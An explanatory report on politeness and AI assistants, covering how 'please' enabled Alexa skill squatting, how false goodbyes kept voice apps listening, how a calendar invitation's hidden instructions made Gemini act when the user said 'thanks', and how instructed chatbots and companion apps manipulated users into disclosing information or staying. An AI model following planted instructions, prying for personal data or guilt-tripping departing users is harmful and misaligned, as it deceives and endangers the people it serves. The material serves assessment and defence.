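Linguists have counted polite words more directly, in single prompts. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) analysed 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Language models first labelled the prompts, and the researchers then checked every label and corrected any errors. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with a politeness or interactional marker fell from 16.2 per cent in 2023 to 10.9 per cent in 2025.

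The difference is too large to attribute to chance in samples of this size. But ChatGPT gained many users in those two years, and the newcomers may have been blunter than the early users. Šekrst and Karlić say their data can't distinguish this from a change in individual habits.

Requests phrased as questions, such as "can you translate this song?", fell from 24.8 to 12.4 per cent of the indirect requests, while sentence fragments rose from 12.5 to 21.7 per cent. A user who once wrote "translate this to English" might now write only "to English". Prompts containing only a greeting, thanks or a goodbye were rare in both years, falling from 2.3 per cent (23 prompts) to 1.6 per cent (16 prompts).

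The 10.9 per cent figure counts prompts, while the 6 per cent from Claude.ai counts conversations, so the gap between them is larger than it looks. If polite markers were spread at random over 10.9 per cent of prompts, 29 per cent of conversations with three prompts would have at least one. Polite prompts probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that share. People may also be more willing to share their friendlier exchanges, and the linguists' category is broader than "please" and "thank you". Still, the comparison is another reason to suspect that the Claude.ai label misses many conversations with just one polite word.

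Neither count carries over easily to other languages. Japanese and Korean speakers show respect through grammar, so a prompt can be courteous without any separate polite word. Usage also varies within English. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) cites research reporting that "please" is routine in Britain, while Americans often avoid it where one person has power over the other. An attack triggered by "please" might therefore affect more British users than American ones, even if both groups were equally considerate.

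### What the older smart-speaker logs recorded

Before chatbots became common, the best records of how people talk to assistants came from smart speakers. In *Understanding the Long-Term Use of Smart Speaker Assistants* (2018), Bentley and colleagues analysed about 65,000 commands that 88 households gave to Google Home speakers over an average of 110 days. Sciuto and colleagues examined more than 278,000 commands to Amazon's Alexa in *Hey Alexa, What's Up?* (2018), and Ammari and colleagues compared users of both products in *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019).

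These studies provide more evidence about routine than about courtesy. People mostly asked for music, looked things up and controlled devices such as lights. Bentley and colleagues found that households gave certain kinds of command at certain times of day and seldom explored new topics. An exploiter could therefore predict when a household would use its speaker and roughly what it would ask for, without analysing polite words.

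Command logs are a poor record of thanks. A smart speaker normally starts recording when it detects its wake word, such as "Alexa", and stops soon after the request. If someone says "thank you" once the music has started, the log may not include it. A log also doesn't reliably show which member of the household was speaking, or whether a "please" was sincere or meant to set an example for a child. To measure courtesy, researchers had to ask people. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, more than half of American smart-speaker owners said they used "please" with the device at least occasionally. Smart speakers are still common enough to matter, as Pew found in 2026 that about a third of Americans have one.

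### Why 6 per cent of conversations could mean 6 or 92 per cent of users

Suppose that 6 per cent of conversations contain a courtesy, and that an attacker can wait through 40 of a user's conversations. If every conversation has the same 6 per cent chance, whoever the user is, then the chance that none of the 40 contains a courtesy is 0.94^40, or about 8 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one.

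Now suppose that the same 6 per cent of users are polite in every conversation and the rest never are. The share of polite conversations is still 6 per cent if everyone uses the assistant equally often. But the chance that a random user ever says the word is now only 6 per cent, however long the attacker waits.

The little evidence that exists suggests that people differ a good deal in how polite they are to assistants. Elsweiler and colleagues analysed the messages of 30 people from Britain and the United States who followed recipes with the help of a chat assistant, secretly played by a person who answered only when asked. The researchers sorted the users by how often they thanked, praised, apologised or softened a request. One was extremely polite, seven were fairly polite, and six asked many questions and were moderately polite. The other 16 mostly typed things like "next". The most polite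 user was the only one to apologise, but never used the word "please".

Each person had only one conversation, so the study can't show whether the polite ones would be polite again. If they would, the answer lies between the two extremes. Eight of the 30 people, or 27 per cent, were in the two polite groups. The middle row of the table below assumes that such users account for all the courtesy, so each is polite in 22.5 per cent of conversations.

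| Who is polite | Users who are polite at least once in 3 conversations | Users who are polite at least once in 40 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in 6% of conversations | 17% | 92% |
| 27% of users, in 22.5% of conversations | 14% | 27% |
| 6% of users, in every conversation | 6% | 6% |

In all three rows, a hundred users with 40 conversations each produce about 240 polite conversations, so an attacker gets the same number of openings. In the top row these come from about 92 different people, and in the bottom row they come from six people who are polite in all 40 of their conversations. Someone who sends a booby-trapped calendar invitation to thousands of strangers may be content if 6 per cent of them are polite. An attacker targeting one person needs to know whether she is one of the polite users, which her past messages would show.

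The chance also depends on how long the invitation stays in view. If that is only a week, and the user has three conversations in that time, the chance in the top row falls from 92 to 17 per cent.

### The number an assessor must collect

An assessor therefore needs the share of users who say the particular word at least once in the period that an attack can wait for it. The operator has to draw a random sample of accounts and follow each one through all its conversations in that period, because neither a poll nor a sample of unconnected conversations can provide this share. About 400 accounts are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points.

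The count should cover exact words, because software triggered by "thanks" won't respond to general friendliness. It should also count greetings, thanks, goodbyes and assent separately, since an exploiter would use each at a different moment. A plain word search will pick up some false matches, such as "thank you for your patience" in an email that a user has pasted in for editing. Someone should therefore check a fresh set of conversations by hand, including enough polite ones to show how many the search misses. In the cooking study, a second linguist relabelled six of the conversations and agreed perfectly with the first on "please", thanks and praise, so people can label these reliably.

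Assessors should keep results separate for chat and agentic products, and for different languages. An assessor without access to an operator's logs can use the Claude.ai figures only to set very wide limits on the share of users who are polite at least once. If 6 per cent of conversations contain a courtesy and each user has 40 conversations, that share could be anywhere from 6 to 100 per cent, depending on how evenly the polite conversations are spread across users.

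## Testing for attacks that wait for a polite word

An attacker can exploit "please" or "thank you" only if some system reacts to the words. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on two systems. On Amazon's smart speakers, "please" could open the wrong app. In Gemini, Google's chatbot and phone assistant, "thank you" could set off instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Both attacks use the word only as a cue. The demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but not how often criminals use them.

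### How "please" could open a different app

Amazon calls the voice apps on its speakers "skills", and users don't have to install them. To open an app called "sleep sounds", a user says "Alexa, open sleep sounds". Amazon's servers transcribe the recording, look for an app's name in the text and pass the request to that app, which runs on its developer's own server.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, found that when several app names were similar, Alexa picked the one that matched the longest part of the command. This is usually sensible, since "Tell me funny cat facts" should open "funny cat facts" even if there is also an app called "cat facts". But the rule treats a courtesy like any other word, so if someone registers an app as "sleep sounds please", the request "Open sleep sounds please" opens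 that app instead of "sleep sounds". This attack is called word squatting, and a user who leaves out the "please" avoids it.

A squatting app can request any information the real one would. Zhang and colleagues found real apps that requested a phone number, a home address or an email address. An app posing as a bank could also give out a false customer-service number.

To find out how many people were exposed, the researchers surveyed 105 Amazon Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners. From a list of phrasings, 64 per cent of the Echo owners and 55 per cent of the Google Home owners ticked "open Sleep Sounds please" as one they had used. The list may have prompted people to choose it, so the published version of the study, *Dangerous Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2019), also reports examples people wrote themselves. Among those who gave valid examples, half of the Echo users and 41 per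 cent of the Google Home users included "please" at least once. These lower figures are more believable, although they still rely on what paid online participants remembered or imagined saying.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the matching rule in a laboratory. They took ten apps from each company's store, built rivals whose names contained an extra word, and played computer-generated commands to the speakers. When the extra word was "please", the rival opened in all ten cases on Alexa and in none on Google, because Google's filter screened out names containing suspicious words. When they changed the spelling but kept the sound, the rival opened in all ten cases on Google too.

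### What happened when real users met the app

The researchers also published several harmless apps in Amazon's store, modelled on a popular one that users opened by saying "sleep sounds". All played sleep sounds, and none collected private information. As a control, the researchers added an app called "incredible fast sleep", which nobody was likely to open by accident. The table shows three weeks of use.

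| Name the user had to say | Users | Immediate exits per user | Requests the app did not recognise, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleep sounds please | 325 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| soothing sleep sounds | 294 | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| the sleep sounds | 144 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| sleep sounds | 109 | 0.51 | 1.59 |
| incredible fast sleep (control) | 200 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The attack may not have misled all 325 users of "sleep sounds please". Some probably wanted that app, just as the 200 users of the control must have wanted theirs. How people used the apps is better evidence of deception than how many people used them. Users of "sleep sounds please" left immediately about ten times as often as users of the control, as people do when they realise they have opened the wrong app. More than a fifth of the requests that the imitation apps did not recognise were for sounds that only the popular app offered.

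The app with "please" in its name also attracted three times as many users as the one that copied the popular name exactly. The matching rule would explain the difference. Alexa seemed to choose at random between apps with the same name, but "sleep sounds please" was the longest match whenever a user added "please".

The researchers' apps had a different welcome message from the original app's, which probably helped people notice the mistake. A real attacker would copy the original message. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) suggests that many users would then notice nothing, because outside apps speak in Alexa's own voice. Of the study's 237 participants, 62 per cent believed that Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says. Even after being told what outside apps were, only 3 per cent recognised a fake parental-control feature as an outside app. Major and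 colleagues also built a private app that opened when someone said "please go away", a phrase that more than half of the participants thought could not open anything.

It is less clear whether anyone has used word squatting to do harm. Zhang and colleagues scanned Amazon's store and found 345 apps with a rival whose name looked like a rephrasing of theirs. One rival was called "me a dog fact", which makes sense only as a way to catch people who say "tell me a dog fact" to reach "dog fact". Its developer may only have wanted more users. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, later examined 90,194 apps collected in January 2020 and found no systematic malicious squatting. Some developers had squatted on their own apps so that users who said the name slightly differently would still reach them.

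This is reassuring about names that sound alike, but Lentzsch and colleagues did not test names with an added "please". They also acknowledged that Amazon's countermeasures might explain why they found so little. Those countermeasures had gaps. *SkillFence* (2022) reports getting Amazon to certify an app called "Phitbit", which sounds the same as the real "Fitbit".

### A goodbye that does not close the app

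Smart speakers had another weakness, in which the polite words came from the app. A voice app's last reply normally includes a setting that ends the session. The app's words didn't have to match that setting, so an app could say "goodbye" and keep listening.

Zhang and colleagues found that saying "stop" or "cancel" did not guarantee that an Alexa app would close, because Alexa passed both words to the running app and relied on the app to close itself. Alexa handled "exit" directly, but only 14 per cent of the Alexa users they surveyed said they used that word, while 91 per cent said they used "stop". During the live trial, people tried to stop or cancel one of the researchers' apps 485 times, and a malicious app could have answered each time with a false goodbye.

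When the survey asked how people knew that a conversation was over, 23 per cent of Echo owners and 37 per cent of Google Home owners chose a "goodbye" or something similar. More, 52 and 45 per cent, relied on the assistant falling silent. An app can just as easily fall silent without ending the conversation, so a false goodbye makes the deception more convincing but isn't essential to it. Only 25 and 18 per cent relied mainly on the device's light, which stays on while the device is listening.

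After a false goodbye, the researchers' test app could keep a session open for more than three minutes on Alexa and more than six on Google Assistant, and for longer if anyone in the room spoke. Google Assistant played a sound when an app closed, but the researchers recorded it and played it from the test app. Their participants could not tell the recording from the real sound.

In 2019, the security company SRLabs showed that apps like this could get into the stores. Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019) describes eight of them, disguised as horoscopes and random-number generators. Store reviewers had little chance of catching them because developers can change an app on their own servers after approval. According to Trend Micro's *Alexa and Google Home Devices can be Abused to Phish and Eavesdrop*, SRLabs waited until after the review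 to make the command "stop" produce a goodbye and a long pause. Amazon and Google removed the apps, but SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019) reports that the attacks still worked when the company retried them that December.

### How "thank you" set off a calendar invitation

An assistant built on a language model can go wrong in this way even without a matching rule. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini by sending a calendar invitation whose title contained instructions for the assistant. This prompt injection has no effect until the user asks Gemini what is in her calendar.

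Gemini's main model, the orchestrator, planned each task and called on separate components for the calendar, email, smart-home devices and so on. The calendar component fetched the user's events and passed their titles to the orchestrator, including the title with the planted instructions. This put the attacker's text in the conversation, where the orchestrator could treat it as a command.

The planted text made Gemini wait until the user thanked it or replied with another short word of approval. When the user read her list of meetings and typed "thanks", Gemini called the smart-home component. In the researchers' demonstrations, this opened the windows of a flat, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. On Android phones, thanking Gemini could also start a video call that showed the user to the attacker, or open a web address that leaked the titles of her meetings.

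The delay helped the attack get around one of Google's precautions. Only the orchestrator could start a component, which was supposed to prevent the calendar component from setting off the smart-home one. By leaving instructions in the conversation for later, the attack got the orchestrator to start the smart-home component. The delay also hid the cause, because, as the news site DIGIT points out, a user who has just said "thank you" has no obvious reason to suspect a calendar event.

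The attacker needed an ordinary computer, moderate skill and the victim's email address. Users can set Google Calendar to accept invitations only from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default, and a coworker or former partner may already count as known. The attack also required the user to ask about her calendar and then thank Gemini in the same conversation, which was a harder condition to meet. An assessor should therefore count how often people say thanks after that kind of request, since the rate may differ from how often they say it in general.

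Nassi and colleagues ran the attacks only on their own accounts and recorded them on video. The videos show that the attacks could work on a product people were using, but not how reliably. They reported no success rate to compare with the ten out of ten on Alexa.

### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. In a statement reprinted in the paper, Google says Gemini now asks the user to confirm sensitive operations, such as controlling a device or acting across several apps. Google also says it improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions. It tested these changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations, and reported that the defences held. According to DIGIT, Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that the research had "directly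 accelerated" the new protections. Google had deployed them by the time the researchers presented their work at the Black Hat security conference in August.

In its statement, Google called the attack scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on its live products. The company may have meant that nobody had used the attacks against real victims. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

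The security expert Bruce Schneier is more pessimistic about the defences. In Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), he argues that current language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, so nobody can block prompt injection as a class. If he is right, a classifier will always miss some attacks. Asking the user to confirm an action, such as opening a window, is a sturdier defence because Gemini can do it without recognising the attack. But this protects only the operations that Google treats as sensitive. In another demonstration, the planted text made Gemini recommend an investment when the user thanked it, which required only a written reply.

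The attacks worked on Gemini in early 2025, when it used models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google ran the repeat tests it describes internally. An assessor in late 2026 therefore can't assume that either the weakness or the fix still applies to the current product, and has to test it directly.

### What the polite word adds

Alexa's matching rule had nothing to do with politeness. In the same laboratory test, rivals with "the" or "app" added to their names also opened ten times out of ten, and those with "my" opened seven times. "Please" had an advantage because more people said it. Of the Echo owners surveyed, 64 per cent ticked the phrasing with "please", 26 per cent the one with "app" and 20 per cent the one with "the". In the live trial, "sleep sounds please" drew more than twice as many users as "the sleep sounds".

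Even that advantage is uncertain, because "soothing sleep sounds", which has no polite word in its name, drew almost as many users. Both apps appeared in the store under the title "Soothing Sleep Sounds", so some people may have found them by browsing.

The attacks on Gemini did not depend on thanks either. In one demonstration, almost any English word of three letters or more from the user made Gemini delete an event from her calendar. The investment advice appeared when the user thanked Gemini, but any other message would have had the same effect because the planted text applied to every reply.

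An attacker who waits for thanks can miss opportunities. Suppose a user asks about her calendar in ten conversations while the invitation is there, and always replies to the answer. An attack triggered by any reply can fire in the first conversation. If she says thanks in 6 per cent of such conversations, independently each time, an attack that waits for thanks has about a 46 per cent chance of firing at least once in the ten.

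Waiting for the user to say thanks gives the attacker better timing, because a user who has just said it is less likely to see what happens next. A thank-you also contains no request, so the assistant has no other task at that moment.

But the attack is also easier to detect, because someone who types "thanks" has not asked for anything, so any action that follows is suspicious. Nassi and colleagues suggest that an assistant could work out its response twice, with and without the outside material, and ask the user to confirm if the results differ. After "thanks", the response without the invitation would be something like "you're welcome", while the response with it would include opening a window. If the attacker had waited for a request about the heating instead, both responses would involve the smart-home component, and the difference would be harder to spot.

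"Thanks" is a convenient cue because it is common and nobody finds it odd, but an attacker could wait for "OK" or "next" if users stopped thanking their assistants.

### What a tester should try

A tester should find out whether a word that asks for nothing can still select an app, start an action or count as consent. Each test should include both polite words and plain fillers such as "the" and "next". If only the polite words have these effects, the fault may lie in a specific rule or filter, but if the fillers have them too, the system is acting on words it should ignore.

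To test app selection, the tester gives the same command with and without the polite word and checks that the same app opens. The store should contain a rival app with the longer name, because otherwise the test will always pass. The tester can set up this rival privately. Google's filter shows why some rival names should sound the same but be spelled differently. For voice apps, the tester should also say "stop", wait for the goodbye, and check on the platform's side whether the session has ended.

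To test whether a user's reply can trigger a planted instruction, the tester should use a harmless one, such as an instruction to turn on a lamp in the laboratory. The tester puts it in a calendar or mailbox set up for the purpose, has the assistant read it, and then replies with "thanks", a filler word or an unrelated question. Some conversations should contain no planted instruction, to show what the assistant does normally. The tester should check the log of tool calls as well as the written replies, since an assistant can answer "you're welcome" and also switch on the lamp.

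These trials need many repetitions because a language model may respond differently each time. A tester needs to see an attack fail about 300 times in a row to be reasonably confident that its true success rate is below 1 per cent, and even then the result applies only to the wordings tested.

Consent matters more now that Google relies on users to confirm actions. When the assistant asks whether to open the windows, the tester answers "thanks", "great" or "sure" and records which replies the assistant accepts as a yes. "Sure" is a reasonable answer to that question, but "thanks" may refer to the list of meetings just above the question, so the assistant should ask again. A "sure" given to an earlier question shouldn't authorise a new action either.

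The tester should also check what writes the question. If the model does, planted text might change "Shall I open the windows?" to "Shall I continue?", and a user who says yes would be agreeing to an action she hasn't been shown. Ordinary code should write the question instead and name the exact action the assistant is about to take.

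## Testing whether a friendly assistant draws out private information

A budgeting assistant that says it finds pensions confusing relies on the user's feeling that she owes it an answer, rather than on her habit of saying "thanks". Experiments show that people tell chatbots a lot about themselves when asked, but there is much less evidence that they do so because the chatbot has confided in them first.

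### A computer that confides first

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) studied how computers could get intimate information from consumers. In her first experiment, people were more likely to reveal it if the computer had first "disclosed" something about itself (reciprocity). Whether the interview worked up to intimate questions gradually (sequence) also affected how likely they were to reveal it.

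The first result suggests reciprocity. A computer's disclosure gives the user no practical reason to reveal more, because learning about the machine doesn't make it any safer to tell it a secret. If she reveals more anyway, she seems to be returning the confidence, much as Fogg and Nass's participants returned a favour.

But a disclosure also shows the user how frank an answer the interviewer expects, and it makes the exchange friendlier. The result for sequence also suggests that people can reveal more without receiving anything first. In a second experiment, Moon found that intimate exchanges could affect how consumers behaved in later interactions, so an assistant's operator might gain more than the information itself.

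### A trial with 502 people

For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) recruited people online who had used chatbots before and randomly assigned each person to one of 12 chatbots. Each chatbot combined one of four sets of standing instructions with one of three language models: a small Mistral model, a small Llama 3 model and a Llama 3 model nearly nine times as large. Participants could talk about whatever they liked. Of the 600 people who finished, the researchers excluded 98, mostly for failing attention checks, which left about 42 per chatbot.

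Software then searched the conversations for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and counted what it found. Its labels agreed well with a researcher's on a sample of 60 conversations. The last column of the table covers 40 people whom the researchers caught giving false information.

| Version | What it did | Personal information it drew out | People caught giving false information |
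|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Chatted, with no instruction to ask for anything | Close to none | 3 |
| Direct | Asked for personal information at every turn | Most, about level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, about level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Helped, sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences, then asked | More than benign, less than the other two | 4 |

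More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to a malicious version gave it some personal information. They most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, and some mentioned their health or income. Zhan and colleagues charted the distribution of how much each person disclosed without giving averages, but their statistical tests support the ranking in the table.

Desmarais (2025) gave a different ranking in the Euronews article *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, reporting that the chatbots using empathy had extracted the most information. The confusion is understandable, because the abstract of Zhan and colleagues' paper calls the social strategies the most effective. But they also counted low suspicion as part of effectiveness, and they acknowledge later in the paper that the reciprocal version obtained "less but more truthful data".

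The ranking may also depend on the model. With the largest model, the reciprocal version was one of the two most successful of the 12 chatbots. All three models are old as of late 2026, and a current model might be better at appearing sympathetic.

### What "up to 12.5 times" is compared with

According to King's College London's announcement, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), malicious chatbots can get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information. The baseline isn't given in the announcement but is most likely the study's benign chatbot. The preprint of the paper contains no such ratio.

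If so, the figure mainly compares asking with not asking. In 85 per cent of its conversations, the benign version rarely asked for personal information, and people volunteered almost none. Ratios become unstable when the baseline is this low. For example, if a malicious chatbot obtained ten facts per conversation and the benign one obtained 0.8, the ratio would be 12.5. If the benign chatbot obtained 0.4, the ratio would double to 25, even though the malicious one still obtained ten.

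Zhan and colleagues also tried a web form as a baseline, offering 50 other people a more personal chat in return for some optional details. Only 24 per cent gave any, and the three people who completed the whole form all entered false information. On the largest model, 93 per cent of people gave personal information to the reciprocal chatbot and 97.5 per cent to the user-benefit one.

The form had a button for continuing without giving any details, while a chatbot user has to ignore the question or refuse to answer. Goffman's rule that people must answer when spoken to may explain part of the gap. That would be an obligation too, but any question can create it, whether or not the chatbot has confided anything.

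### What the participants noticed

People who used the direct and user-benefit versions often realised something was wrong. They rated these versions as riskier than the other two and the questions as less relevant. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Some gave an obviously false name or only a rough age.

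Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, and participants trusted it about as much as the benign one. In *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025), an announcement by the Universitat Politècnica de València, co-author José Such says people noticed strange questions under some strategies but followed the social strategies naturally.

The differences in honesty are fairly convincing. The researchers asked participants whether they had given false information and checked some of their answers against the recruitment site's records. The records supported what 57 of 61 people said about their own honesty. However, the counts of personal information include false answers, so the reciprocal version may compare better on true facts than it does in the table. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many true facts each version obtained.

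Before the conversation, participants knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's full purpose and why they had withheld it. Participants could then withdraw themselves and their data without penalty.

### Chatbots with a hidden target

*Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that were harder to notice and usually sought a particular kind of information, such as financial details. In November 2024, 84 adults in China each had nine conversations with chatbots about study, work or daily life. Most had technical backgrounds, and their average age was 24. The control chatbot also had a hidden aim and disguised its questions, but it lacked the persuasive strategies the researchers were testing. This makes it a better baseline than a chatbot that hardly asks anything.

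Even the control obtained some personal information in 55 per cent of the targeted conversations, compared with 97 per cent for the chatbots using strategies. The targeted kind of information came up in 20 per cent of the control's conversations and 62 per cent of the others, and the paper's headline increase of 205 per cent comes from this difference. But the same passage gives the control's success rate as 33 per cent. The best strategy's success rate was 73 per cent, an improvement of 124 per cent on that baseline. The paper doesn't explain why it has two baselines.

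The best strategy adapted to each user. Another strategy, called social influence, included reciprocity and appeals to what other people do. It obtained the most information overall, at 3.7 items per conversation, but only 0.31 items of the targeted kind. The 0.31 figure is doubtful, because the paper also reports that social influence succeeded in 53.5 per cent of conversations. If both figures refer to the same conversations, the average should be at least 0.535.

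Users often thought that the chatbots needed the information to help them. One student gave a phone number in return for promised study reminders. Another user refused to reveal a work password because company policy forbade it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation, basing this partly on the good ratings users gave the chatbots for trust and satisfaction. Those ratings are indirect evidence, since someone can notice prying questions and still like the advice.

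One participant found the chatbot hard to refuse because of its "enthusiastic appearance". This is the clearest description of feeling obliged in either study, but it comes from one person, who was responding to the chatbot's enthusiasm, not to a personal disclosure from it.

### Duty, comfort or better questions

The number of questions explains much of the extra disclosure. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the three malicious versions asked for personal information at similar rates, and all obtained far more than the benign version, which rarely asked. The Mistral model tended to stop asking after two or three rounds and obtained the least of the three models. The largest model often asked several questions at once and obtained the most.

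People also answered most of the questions, whatever the chatbot's style. On the largest model, participants responded to 84 per cent of the user-benefit version's requests for personal information and 88 per cent of the reciprocal version's. The sympathy and stories may have raised the response rate slightly, but a four-point gap is weak evidence that people felt a strong duty to reciprocate.

The quality of the questions also mattered. A user who wanted advice about changing jobs was annoyed when the user-benefit version asked for a name and age. The reciprocal version asked a user planning a honeymoon how the couple had met, which was related to the topic. The answer revealed that they had met at 16 and that the user's mother opposed the relationship, which is more private than a simple count of facts would suggest.

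Comfort is a good explanation for why participants saw little risk in the reciprocal version and answered it more honestly. They described it as supportive and said its tone reassured them. It also promised confidentiality, which could have made them more willing to talk even without the sympathy.

Research from 2026 makes the comfort explanation more plausible but doesn't test it directly. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more heard and validated by AI's empathetic replies than by human ones, but still preferred to receive empathy from a person. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Dubé (2026) had 307 people rate dating profile answers that were all written by a language model. The perceived quality of the answers made a significant difference to how close people felt, but labelling the writer as a human or an AI did not. Neither result shows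 how much people would reveal in return.

The case that participants disclosed information because they felt a duty to reciprocate is weaker. The reciprocal chatbot told stories about other people, so it was hardly confiding in the user as Moon's computer had. A few participants found these stories "inauthentic" or "unnecessary", while none complained about the supportive tone. If participants had disclosed information because they felt they owed it, the stories should have helped create that feeling.

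Zhan and colleagues also measured how strongly each participant believed in returning favours, but report this only as a check that the groups were similar. They could use the same data to test the duty explanation. If it is right, people who feel strongly about returning favours should reveal more than others to the reciprocal version, and this difference should be smaller with the direct version.

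### Separating a debt from a pleasant conversation

A new experiment could separate these explanations by asking every participant the same questions. In the first part, an assistant either confides something about itself or has an equally long and friendly conversation without confiding anything. In the second part, either the same assistant or an unfamiliar one from a different company asks a fixed list of personal questions. Ordinary code should supply the questions, so that the model can't add any or change their order.

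If a user feels she owes a confidence in return, she should feel she owes it to the assistant that confided in her. Switching to a new assistant should therefore reduce disclosure more after a confidence than after a friendly conversation. The new assistant will be less familiar in both cases, so unfamiliarity should not by itself explain the difference. The first assistant's frankness may also encourage her to be frank with anyone, but that effect should carry over to the new assistant.

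Suppose people answer 80 per cent of the questions when they come from an assistant that has confided in them, but 65 per cent when they come from a new one. After a friendly conversation in which the assistant confides nothing, they answer 70 per cent for the same assistant and 65 per cent for a new one. Changing the assistant lowers the response rate by 15 percentage points in the first case and five in the second. The ten-point difference is the estimate of how much feeling indebted to the assistant for confiding in them raises the response rate.

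Detecting an extra effect of half a standard deviation requires about 128 people in each of the four groups, or 512 altogether. In a fifth group, the friendly assistant could choose its own questions but ask no more than in the other groups. Comparing this group with the one where the friendly assistant asks fixed questions would show how much the choice of questions adds.

### Running the test responsibly

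An assessor who only wants to know whether a product draws out private information, not why people disclose it, can use a simpler design. One group uses the assistant as the operator has configured it, a second uses a plain version that asks only for what the task needs, and a third gets the configured version's questions in a neutral tone. The difference in disclosure between the first and third groups shows the effect of friendliness, and the difference between the second and third shows the effect of the extra questions.

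The main measure should be the share of unnecessary personal questions that people answer truthfully. The assessor should also record how many of these questions the assistant asks and how sensitive the answers are. People who stop talking to the assistant must stay in the analysis. Zhan and colleagues excluded 30 participants for interacting too little, but anyone who quit because of prying questions had protected their privacy.

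Answer length is a poor measure of how much private information people disclose. Valli (2026), in *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, compared spoken and typed answers in 252 interviews run by AI. Spoken answers had 236 per cent more words, but people rated their willingness to open up about the same whether they spoke or typed.

After the conversation, and before revealing the study's purpose, the assessor should ask participants how risky the conversation felt and what information the assistant seemed to be trying to get. The assessor should ask whether they felt they owed the assistant an answer only after these questions, because asking could suggest the idea.

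Telling people in advance that the assistant will try to extract information would spoil the test, so researchers have to withhold part of the study's purpose until the debriefing. An ethics board should approve this. Participants should still know from the start that the researchers are recording the conversation, who may read it, and that they can skip any question or leave with full pay. The assistant must not promise confidentiality that the study can't provide.

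Most tests don't need real secrets. The assessor can ask for mildly personal facts and check some of them against details that participants have already agreed to share. For sensitive subjects such as health or debt, the assessor can ask only whether participants would answer, and record yes or no. This measures intention instead of behaviour, but avoids collecting the information.

Where possible, the assessor should run the assistant on computers the research team controls. Zhan and colleagues did this and encrypted the conversations. *Power of Words* hosted two of its models locally but used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write every reply, so the conversations went through an outside company. Removing names doesn't make conversations safe to share. Zhan and colleagues decided not to publish theirs because a sequence of jobs and dates could identify someone. Participants also talk about relatives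 and friends, who haven't agreed to take part.

After the debriefing, the assessor should delete each conversation unless the participant opts in to having it kept. In *Power of Words*, participants could ask the researchers to delete their data, and none did. They may have been content, but someone who finds it hard to refuse a chatbot may also find it hard to ask a researcher to delete data.

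## Checking how an assistant responds to a goodbye

A companion app can use a goodbye as a cue that the user is about to leave, and can exploit the user's sense of obligation to answer its reply. An assessor therefore has to check what the app replies and whether the reply keeps people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises the main research on these goodbyes, which De Freitas did with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp.

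The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 23.2 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot for casual talk, 11.5 per cent of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 11.8 per cent of those from a laboratory study. More than half of the longest conversations contained one. Someone who closes the window without saying goodbye never sees the app's reply, so only people who say goodbye are exposed to it, and they are most likely to be exposed after a long conversation.

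### What six apps replied

The researchers then audited six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. A simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read every reply, decided whether it was emotionally manipulative, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, almost always agreeing with each other.

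| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses her with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something she will miss if she goes | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding her back, or implies that she needs permission to go | 13% |
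| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if she had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59 per cent of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57 per cent, Replika to 31 per cent, Character.ai to 26.5 per cent and Chai to 13.5 per cent. Flourish gave none in 200 replies, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

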